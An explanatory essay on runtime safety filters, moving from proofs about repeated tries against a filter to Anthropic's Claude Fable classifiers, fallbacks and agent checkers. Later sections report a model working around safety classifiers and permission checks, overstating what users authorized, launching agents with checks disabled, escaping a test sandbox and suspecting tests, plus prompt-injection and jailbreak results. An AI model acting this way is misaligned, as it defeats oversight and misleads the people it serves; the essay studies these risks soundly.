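The policy doesn't have to be hostile, as Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. The paper is a draft that offers proofs and no experiments, but its main example is easy to check by hand. Suppose a filter tests each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts 5 percent of harmful ones. When it rejects a proposal, the policy makes another, and the first accepted action goes to the motors. If all the proposals are harmful and the filter's errors are independent, the probability that it rejects k proposals in a row is 0.95ᵏ. The probability that it accepts a harmful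 one is therefore

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40 percent for 10 proposals and 92 percent for 50. Wan and colleagues point out that modern systems routinely retry after a rejection or generate several candidates and pick one.

If the filter is wrong about either all the harmful proposals at once or none of them, extra tries don't raise the risk that one gets through. If its errors overlap as little as possible, the risk grows even faster with more tries than if they were independent.

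| Harmful proposals | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

The example also assumes that the policy proposes only harmful actions. If half its proposals are harmless and the filter accepts nearly all of those, the chance that the first accepted action is harmful is still about 5 percent.

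An engineer could make the test stricter, but it would then reject more harmless proposals. To keep the total risk at 5 percent over 50 tries, regardless of how the errors are related, the filter would have to accept only 0.1 percent of harmful proposals. Suppose it relies on one noisy measurement per proposal, and the readings for harmful and harmless proposals follow bell curves four standard deviations apart. Reducing the share of harmful proposals it accepts from 5 percent to 0.1 percent would then reduce the share of harmless ones it accepts from 99 percent to 82 percent. A policy that makes 500 tries would need an even stricter test.

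### Checking a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues recommend measuring the filter's errors differently. Before it checks any proposal, the filter computes the full set of actions it will accept. The set fails if it contains any harmful action, meaning one that would break the safety rule or leave the fallback unable to recover. A filter has setwise soundness at the 5 percent level if, at each step, the probability of such a failure is at most 5 percent.

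At least 95 percent of the time, the set of acceptable actions contains nothing harmful, so a policy can't find a harmful action in it even with a million tries. In the remaining cases, a policy might find one on its first try, but the total risk is still no more than 5 percent, however many tries it makes. By comparison, when 50 harmful actions are available, the filter that tests actions separately accepts at least one of them 92 percent of the time.

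Wan and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition is enough if the limit has to hold for every possible policy. The worst policy would know the system's true state and choose a harmful action whenever the set contained one, so its rate of harmful actions would equal the set's failure rate. They don't claim that setwise soundness is necessary for avoiding accidents, since an action that takes the system out of the recoverable region might still turn out well.

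One way to build such a set is to estimate the range of states the system could be in and accept only actions that are safe in all of them. The robot in the earlier example approaches a wall at 2 m/s. It needs about 1.31 meters to accelerate safely until the next check, 1.2 meters to hold its speed and 1 meter to brake. If its sensor places the wall between 1.25 and 1.35 meters away, accelerating is safe at the far end of that range but not at the near end, so the set contains only holding speed and braking. Both actions are safe if the true distance is within the range. Otherwise the set may include an unsafe action, but the policy can't make that more likely by proposing more actions.

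A more precise sensor might place the wall between 1.31 and 1.33 meters away, and the robot could then accelerate too. In this design, better sensors give the policy more freedom at the same level of risk.

Over a whole run, the probability of an accident is at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Here Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the estimated range, εₜ is the probability that the filter makes an error at step t in computing which actions are safe throughout that range, and η is the probability that the engineers' safety proof fails for some other reason.

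The middle term can grow quickly. The robot arm in Thumm and Althoff's simulation chose a new target five times a second, or 18,000 times an hour. If each εₜ were 1 in 10,000, the sum after an hour would be 1.8, which is useless as a limit because a probability can never exceed 1. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend an exact calculation without random sampling, which makes every εₜ zero. The only statistical error left is in the estimate of the state.

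Every part of that estimate has to be right at the same time. If a robot measures 13 independent quantities and the estimated range for each has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value, the chance that all 13 ranges do is only 51 percent.

Letting a learner submit a ranked list of actions to a shield adds no risk, because a lower-ranked action has to be in the same set of safe actions as the first. Standard Simplex designs consider one command per step and assume that the decision module knows the exact state, so the problem with repeated tries doesn't come up. Wan and colleagues treat both designs as special cases of their theorem.

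### When two situations look the same

A filter can easily achieve setwise soundness by rejecting every action. Accepting useful actions as well is harder, and whether the filter can do so depends on what it can observe.

Suppose a robot arm could save time by reaching behind a box. This is safe if the space is empty and harmful if someone's hand is there. Wan and colleagues prove that for any filter,

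ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

- ᾱ is the setwise risk, the probability that the filter's set contains a harmful action when the hand is there.
- β is the loss of usefulness, the probability that the filter forbids the reach when the space is empty.
- δ measures how well the filter's information distinguishes the two situations. It is 0 if the information is the same in both and 1 if the filter can always tell them apart. If the two were equally likely, the best possible guess would be right with probability (1 + δ)/2.

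When the hand is there, the filter allows the reach with probability at most ᾱ, because allowing it is one way for the set to fail. Changing the situation can change the probability of any decision by at most δ, so when the space is empty the filter allows the reach with probability at most ᾱ + δ. By the definition of β, that probability is 1 − β. Therefore 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ, and rearranging this proves the bound.

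If the camera can't see behind the box, δ is 0. A filter that keeps the risk at 1 percent must then forbid the reach at least 99 percent of the time, even when nobody is there. If δ is 0.6, so that the best guess is right 80 percent of the time, the filter must forbid at least 39 percent of safe reaches. A cleverer program can't lower these minimums, because the proof makes no assumption about how the filter decides.

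More measurements can help only if they carry information about the difference. If the box blocks the camera's view completely, more pictures from the same place add nothing. For one common sensor model, Wan and colleagues show that the upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so doubling that limit takes four times as many measurements.

The arm can still work safely near the box. Engineers could put up a barrier so that no hand can get behind the box. The filter could accept only movements that are safe whether or not a hand is there, such as reaching in front of the box. If no movement meets that condition, the fallback can take over.

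A fish faces a similar limit. If the wave from a snake's feint feels the same as the wave from an ordinary attack, no rule can make the fish respond differently to the two. The C-start suits the ordinary attack, which is probably more common.

### What has to be true

The limit on accidents holds for every policy, even if engineers replace the policy in the middle of a run. To establish this, Wan and colleagues need several assumptions about everything other than the policy.

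- **The no-bypass rule.** The policy's suggestions may also shrink the accepted set, but unverified information from the policy, such as a report of its own confidence, must not enlarge it.
- **A proven fallback.** Engineers must show in advance that the system stays safe if it carries out only safe proposals and uses the fallback otherwise. The theorem takes this proof as given, with η as the probability that it fails.
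- **Error rates that don't depend on the policy.** Suppose engineers test a distance sensor with a policy that keeps to well-lit rooms. A new policy might drive into dark ones, where the sensor is worse, and the measured error rate would no longer apply.
- **A single filter.** If several filters guard different routes to the motors, engineers have to redo the calculation of risk.

A technical condition also keeps the probabilities well defined, and it always holds when the policy chooses from a finite list of actions.

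A small gap in the no-bypass rule can undermine even a very good filter. If 1 percent of actions reach the motors unchecked and 20 percent of those are harmful, at least 0.2 percent of all actions are harmful, however strict the filter is with the rest. Some real AI systems have had routes to the outside world that no filter covered, so engineers have to test whether every action passes through the filter.

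### Who is harmed when the filter is wrong?

Wan and colleagues' limit covers the worst possible policy. Most policies will do better, by an amount that depends partly on whether they gain anything from the filter's errors.

Thumm and Althoff's arm lost a point for every step, so arriving a second sooner was worth 5 points. Suppose a filter can't detect hands below the edge of the table, and a path through that space saves a second. If hitting a hand there neither delays the arm nor lowers its reward, training will favor the path. This happens even if the policy has no information about the filter or the person, because training reinforces whatever earns more reward. A filter that misses 5 percent of the harmful paths the policy proposes early in training could miss a much larger share later.

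This can happen only if the same errors recur, since training can't exploit an error that never happens twice. But a preference for harmful actions can increase the risk even when the errors are random. Suppose a policy proposes ten actions and carries out the fastest one the filter accepts. If the five fastest are harmful, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the policy carries out a harmful action 23 percent of the time.

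Hamilton and colleagues' docking experiments support part of this argument, since policies trained without a penalty did not learn to avoid what the filter prevented. But the experiments don't show whether policies find a filter's gaps, because that filter had none during training.

If a mouse that has learned to ignore shadows is wrong about a hawk, it dies, and so do the brain circuits that suppressed its escape. In terms of the cost rule, the same animal bears both the cost C and the loss L. But if the arm's reward doesn't count injuries, L is zero for the purposes of training, so no probability of danger, however high, would make an override worthwhile.

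Animals also take risks that their defenses would prevent. In Ydenberg and Dill's account of escape, an animal with good food should let a predator come closer before fleeing. Feeding and defense conflict here, but the animal that gets the meal is also the one that might be caught, so the danger still counts against staying.

Mating is a harder case for the idea of a shared interest, because natural selection favors leaving offspring over living long. A male that keeps courting under a shadow and gets caught may still leave more offspring than one that hides and survives. Selection could then favor ignoring a defense even though this shortens the animal's life.

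An animal's learning can also go wrong much as the arm's training did. The bait in a mousetrap tastes like any other food, and the trap gives off none of the signs that make a mouse flee. But a mouse that dies in a trap can't return for more bait, while the arm's policy could repeat a rewarded collision thousands of times during training.

A racing car that crashes can't win, so its policy loses reward when the filter misses a danger to the car. The arm's filter protects someone else, and that person's injury doesn't affect the policy's reward unless engineers add a penalty for collisions. Even then, if the collision detector uses the same camera as the filter, both will miss a hand below the edge of the table.

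## Do the safety filters beside today's AI models fit the pattern?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, puts safety filters beside the most capable ones. Its Claude Fable models are a good test of the comparison because their layout looks like a Simplex controller. When a filter flags a request, a less capable model can take over. Fable is a large language model that can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. In this comparison, it is the learned policy and its reply is the proposed action.

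### From a request to a reply

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the same underlying model has two names. Fable is for general use and has the full set of filters. Mythos has some of the filters lifted, and at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that Anthropic trains to recognize certain kinds of content. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what happens to a request sent to Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1:

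1. The classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, including files and web search results. Text that the user never typed can therefore set them off.
2. They look for four things: offensive hacking techniques, biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its outputs (distillation), and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI models.
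3. If no classifier fires, Fable answers.
4. If one fires, the system blocks Fable and usually runs the request again on an Opus model. Biology and chemistry go to Opus 5, and hacking goes to the older Opus 4.8. A notice tells the user about the switch.
5. Opus has filters of its own, which may block the request too.
6. Opus answers for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the original request is still there, Fable's classifiers may fire again.

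Users can turn off the automatic switch, but not the classifiers. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get no fallback until they set one up, so a block stops the reply.

A classifier can also fire partway through Fable's answer, when some of the text may already have reached the user. By contrast, a Simplex decision module checks each command before it takes effect.

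The handover rules depend on how capable the main model is. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 never hands over biology questions, because it is worse than Fable at long research tasks that could lead to serious risks. The newer, more capable Opus 5.5 does hand over questions about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses.

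### A deliberately broad biology filter

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a safety filter blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company's tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic expected the filter to frustrate legitimate users but judged that missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic, so the cost rule applies here with a very large loss. The company says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the filter.

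Biology is hard to filter because beneficial and harmful work can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning an attack can also describe the work as ordinary research.

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter. With advice from experts inside and outside the company, it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of plain-language rules for what to allow and block. It then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Users could ask about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology with far fewer interruptions, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still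 went to Opus 5.

Anthropic kept a safety margin by having the classifier block some requests that are very likely harmless. Engineers can use a robot's speed and brakes to calculate, in meters, the margin it needs when approaching a wall. The margin between harmless and dangerous questions has no such unit, so Anthropic has to judge its width by testing examples.

A filter may trigger fewer fallbacks because it has become more accurate or just because it has become less sensitive. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones and still generally fires on harmful and dual-use content. The announcement includes no figure for misses, so outsiders can't check how much of the 85 percent drop in fallbacks came from greater accuracy.

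### What has changed since August

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with the same biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's safety tests, Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for security flaws, which many defenders need to do. But because the model is better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for other security work. The filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were more likely to fire than Opus 5's.

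Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 55 percent fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Biology blocks fell by about 40 percent and cybersecurity blocks by about 60 percent. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Fable still blocks most biology research.

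Multiplying the two biology figures (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09) would put fallbacks at about 9 percent of their launch level. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic measured the two figures on different models and perhaps on a different mix of requests.

False alarms also affect work that has nothing to do with biology or hacking. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos scored 60.9 percent and Fable 55.8 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity filter intervened.

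Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a gap of only 0.7 points for the newest version, between 75.3 and 74.6 percent. This gap was measured on a different benchmark, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the filter.

### How the parts compare with Simplex

| | Simplex controller | Claude Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | Any unverified controller | Fable |
| Monitor | A verified test of where a command would lead | Classifiers trained from written rules |
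| Fallback | A controller that engineers have proved safe | A less capable Opus model with its own filters |
| Condition for a safe handover | The system is still in the recoverable region | No equivalent |
| Return of control | By hand, in the original design | By hand, when the user switches back |
| Who can change the rules | Engineers | Anthropic |

Despite their similar layout, the monitors work differently. A program computes a shield directly from a formal rule, so the shield follows the rule exactly. Anthropic's classifier learns from examples that illustrate its rules, so it can err if the rules describe harm badly or if it learned them badly. Engineers usually keep a filter separate so that they can verify it, but this one is also learned, so keeping it separate doesn't let them prove it correct.

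Keeping the classifiers separate from Fable does have other advantages. Anthropic revised the biology classifier within weeks without having to change Fable. The classifiers also don't depend on Fable itself refusing requests.

A recoverable region for a conversation would be a set of conversations in which no one has yet received dangerous help, and from which Opus could answer anything the user wrote next without leaving the set. No formula determines when an explanation of virology becomes dangerous help. Physics limits where a braking robot can be a tenth of a second later, but no equations limit the user's next message in this way. The system also can't take back a reply, just as an insulin pump can't take back a dose. The user can save the reply and combine it with answers from other conversations or other companies' models.

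Refusing to answer would be a much easier fallback to defend, because a refusal gives the user almost no new information. When Anthropic suspects distillation on Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, it blocks the request and no other model answers. In biology, though, refusing would leave every student whose question was wrongly flagged without an answer. Handing the question to Opus instead makes a false alarm much less harmful, which justifies a more sensitive filter.

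### When the fallback is the weaker model

Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the biology fallback because it can't help a malicious user as much as Fable can. But a less capable model may be worse at handling a different kind of danger.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports tests of such attacks with the normal filters and fallbacks switched on. In one test, according to paddo, 64 percent of requests went to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from a fallback's answer, with none from Fable's own 2,826 answers. In a test of models operating a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks involved a fallback.

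The comparison isn't entirely fair to the fallbacks, because the classifiers had already removed the most suspicious requests and left Fable the easier ones. Testers would have to give both models the same requests to find out which resists attacks better.

Another result that paddo quotes from the system card avoids part of this problem. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, meaning that it behaved slightly less as its developers intended. Anthropic attributes the difference to the fallback models answering some requests that Mythos would have refused, so in those cases the override made the outcome worse.

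A full Simplex proof rules this out for the hazards it covers, because the fallback must keep the system safe starting from any state in which it might take over. Opus only has to be less useful to an attacker than Fable. Paddo overstates the problem in calling the safety mechanism the weakest link in the combined system, because the tests deliberately concentrated on attacks and the fallbacks did no harm in a separate prompt injection benchmark.

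### Filters on what agents do

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as running commands or changing files, as well as answering questions. Its actions can be easier to check than a conversation because they often have a fixed format and pass through software that can stop them.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models that advise operators of industrial plants. In one example, a chemical reactor loses its cooling. A model might identify the fault correctly and still recommend an action that relies on a bad flow sensor, violates a procedure or comes too late.

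In ADMITBench, the model has to submit each recommendation as a structured record that includes the proposed action, the evidence for it and a recovery plan. A separate program then applies five checks:

1. Is the record complete and consistent?
2. Is the evidence valid?
3. Does the model understand the hazard?
4. Do the plant's procedures and the model's authority allow the action?
5. What would the action do to the plant?

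A record that fails any check is ineligible. When the evidence is poor, holding, verifying and passing the problem to a person are all valid actions.

The ADMITBench paper cites Simplex as a precedent for treating a capable AI component as untrusted, but states that ADMITBench does not inherit the formal guarantees of a verified system. ADMITBench scores proposals offline and doesn't control a plant. Its checks are repeatable but depend on engineers' judgments about each plant, and so far it covers only two plants, a reactor and a distillation column.

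Some of its rules would suit a real filter. The model's authority can shrink when evidence is poor, but it can't grow just because the model's output says more is needed. The model also can't shorten the period over which the program checks for consequences, because that could leave delayed harm undetected.

Misra and colleagues also describe two filters that work while an agent is running. In AgentSpec, engineers write rules that each have a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. ShieldAgent checks an agent's sequence of actions against an explicit version of a policy. Enforcing a written rule can guarantee that an agent follows it now. A shield also guarantees that the agent will always have a permitted action left, but this requires a model of everything the agent's surroundings might do, and nobody has such a model of the internet.

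Some dangerous actions break no simple rule. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free up a company's disk space. It finds a folder of backups labeled "active", misreads the label, and deletes the only backups from which the company could restore its database. The delete command is valid, and the agent has permission to run it.

The filter sends each proposed change to a panel of other AI models, which can read information about the system but can't alter anything. The panel includes different kinds of models in different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. Some roles have a veto, and riskier changes need stronger agreement. A final gate carries out a change only if the change comes with a valid, signed record of the votes.

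In tests based on 500 scenarios, a single AI checker approved 18.5 percent of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3 percent. The median check took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. That could be acceptable for a database but would be far too slow for a robot arm. The safety results also exclude ambiguous scenarios, which would be the hardest for a filter that judges meaning.

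A panel helps only as far as its members make different mistakes. Suppose that three checkers each approve 18.5 percent of unsafe changes and that all three must agree. Together they will approve about 0.6 percent if their errors are independent, but still 18.5 percent if they always make the same errors. He and Yu warn that models with similar training can fail together, and that an attacker could hide instructions in the material the panel reads. He and Yu's design can mechanically check whether a change has the required approval, which is a version of the no-bypass rule, but they don't claim to prove that an approved change is safe.

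That rule can fail in practice. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 internally, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Together they made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored, which could still mean up to 100 cases per million outputs.

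Later models seem less likely to do this. Anthropic tested several in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain a program. Most scenarios were impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security. However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior outside tests harder to predict.

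### Force limits under a learned robot policy

A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes in camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs a robot's movements. General-purpose models can now control robots too. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's description of robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap under Fable 5.2's control. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1.

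None of the four categories that Fable's classifiers look for involves physical movement, so a separate filter against collisions would have to be part of the robot's own control system.

A force limit is one of the simplest such filters. Suppose an arm turns around a single joint, and its hand is 0.5 meters from that joint. To keep the hand from pushing on anything with more than 100 newtons (roughly the weight of 10 kilograms), the controller stops the arm unless

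|measured torque − expected torque| ≤ 0.5 × 100 = 50 newton-meters.

Torque is the turning force at the joint, and the expected torque is what the arm needs to hold itself up and make the movement. The limit works the same way whether the command comes from a person, a vision-language-action model or Fable.

Even this filter needs a correct model. If the hand picks up a 2-kilogram object that the controller doesn't account for, the estimate of the contact force can be wrong by about 20 newtons, so the arm might stop too early or push with up to 120 newtons. But an engineer can find this error by weighing the object, and can then correct it.

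A force limit also acts only after contact, like the spinal reflex that lifts a foot off a tack. A collision check can act earlier, but it needs data on where people are. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that safety requirements refer to objects and distances, while a camera supplies pixels. It recommends that the component that recognizes pedestrians also report its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, so that the monitor doesn't treat uncertain detections as certain.

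The paper proposes combining two kinds of intervention. A filter would reject or adjust individual commands when the problem is local. If an important assumption failed or uncertainty became too high, a verified controller would take over and perform a simple action such as braking or hovering. Engineers could use tests to help set the threshold for intervening, but the paper stresses that such a threshold is not a formal guarantee.

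This is a research plan, not a trial of a finished robot. RoboDojo doesn't fill the gap because it scores task completion, not how often a force limit would have to intervene or whether it would work. The tests of the simulated arm with and without its braking program are closer to the evidence we need, but that arm only had to reach target positions. A robot that takes instructions in words can do harm in many more ways. For example, it could pour bleach into someone's drinking glass without coming near a force limit.

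### How precisely can engineers specify the harm?

The filters in the table run roughly from the easiest harm to specify to the hardest.

| Filter | What it must recognize | How engineers can specify it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-force limit | Too much force | One number to compare with a sensor reading |
| Robot collision check | A path that a person could enter before the arm stops | Geometry, with assumptions about speed and braking |
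| ADMITBench | An action that breaks a plant's procedures or has dangerous effects | Written rules and a model of the plant |
| Panel for cloud systems | A change that is wrong for the situation | Partly with rules, partly through the judgment of AI models |
| Fable's cybersecurity classifier | Help with an attack | Categories and examples |
| Fable's biology classifier | Help that could lead to a weapon | Categories and examples, though the same work may have a good purpose |

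A joint-force limit is the closest to a reflex, because a simple physical signal triggers a fixed response. The collision check needs more information, but engineers can still state its rule exactly. Filters farther down the table have to interpret meaning. "Never open the database to the public internet" is an easy rule to write, but "Never make a change that is out of proportion to the problem" requires whoever applies it to judge what is proportionate.

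Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from most clearly dangerous to most clearly benign. Intent still matters because a defender and an attacker may both search the same code for flaws.

In the hardest biology cases, the request may not contain the information the filter needs. A vaccine developer and a weapon maker could ask the same question about growing a virus. The filter is then like the robot arm whose camera can't see behind a box. Even if the filter is retrained on more text, it can reliably refuse the weapon maker only by refusing the vaccine developer almost as often.

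This may explain why the August update helped patients and students much more than professional biologists. A question about a blood test looks different from a question about designing a toxin, so a better classifier can separate them. Anthropic needs information from outside the conversation to distinguish a biologist from an attacker who asks the same question about a virus. Its verification programs provide some of that information by vetting life scientists and security teams, who then get access to models with looser filters. Vetting can also fail, since an approved organization could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

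### The case for a filter without a proof

Anthropic could release Fable with an imperfect filter, release it without one, or hold it back. A filter that stops most dangerous requests can be well worth having even if nobody can prove it stops all of them. At launch, Fable's filters fired in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic, so most people could use the model without interruption.

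Some outside testing also supports the filters. Paddo reports that the company Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 alone to produce a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, and never succeeded. It obtained four exploits, but only by bringing in a second, weaker model each time. Those results partly reflect a limit of guarding one model at a time, since Fable's filters can't control what another model does. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5.1.

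A filter that users can try repeatedly needs more than a low error rate on each request. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for many requests that its classifiers block before any reply, including those about biology. Fable 5.2's safeguards also check for patterns of misuse across several requests, which could catch someone who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. Neither step caps the total risk, but both make it harder to search for the filter's mistakes.

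Anthropic asks users to report requests that its filter wrongly blocked, and a frustrated biology student has good reason to do so, but someone who has just received help with a weapon will not report the error. The company can therefore learn from complaints where its filter is too strict, but it has to find most of the misses itself, through monitoring and deliberate attacks on the filter.
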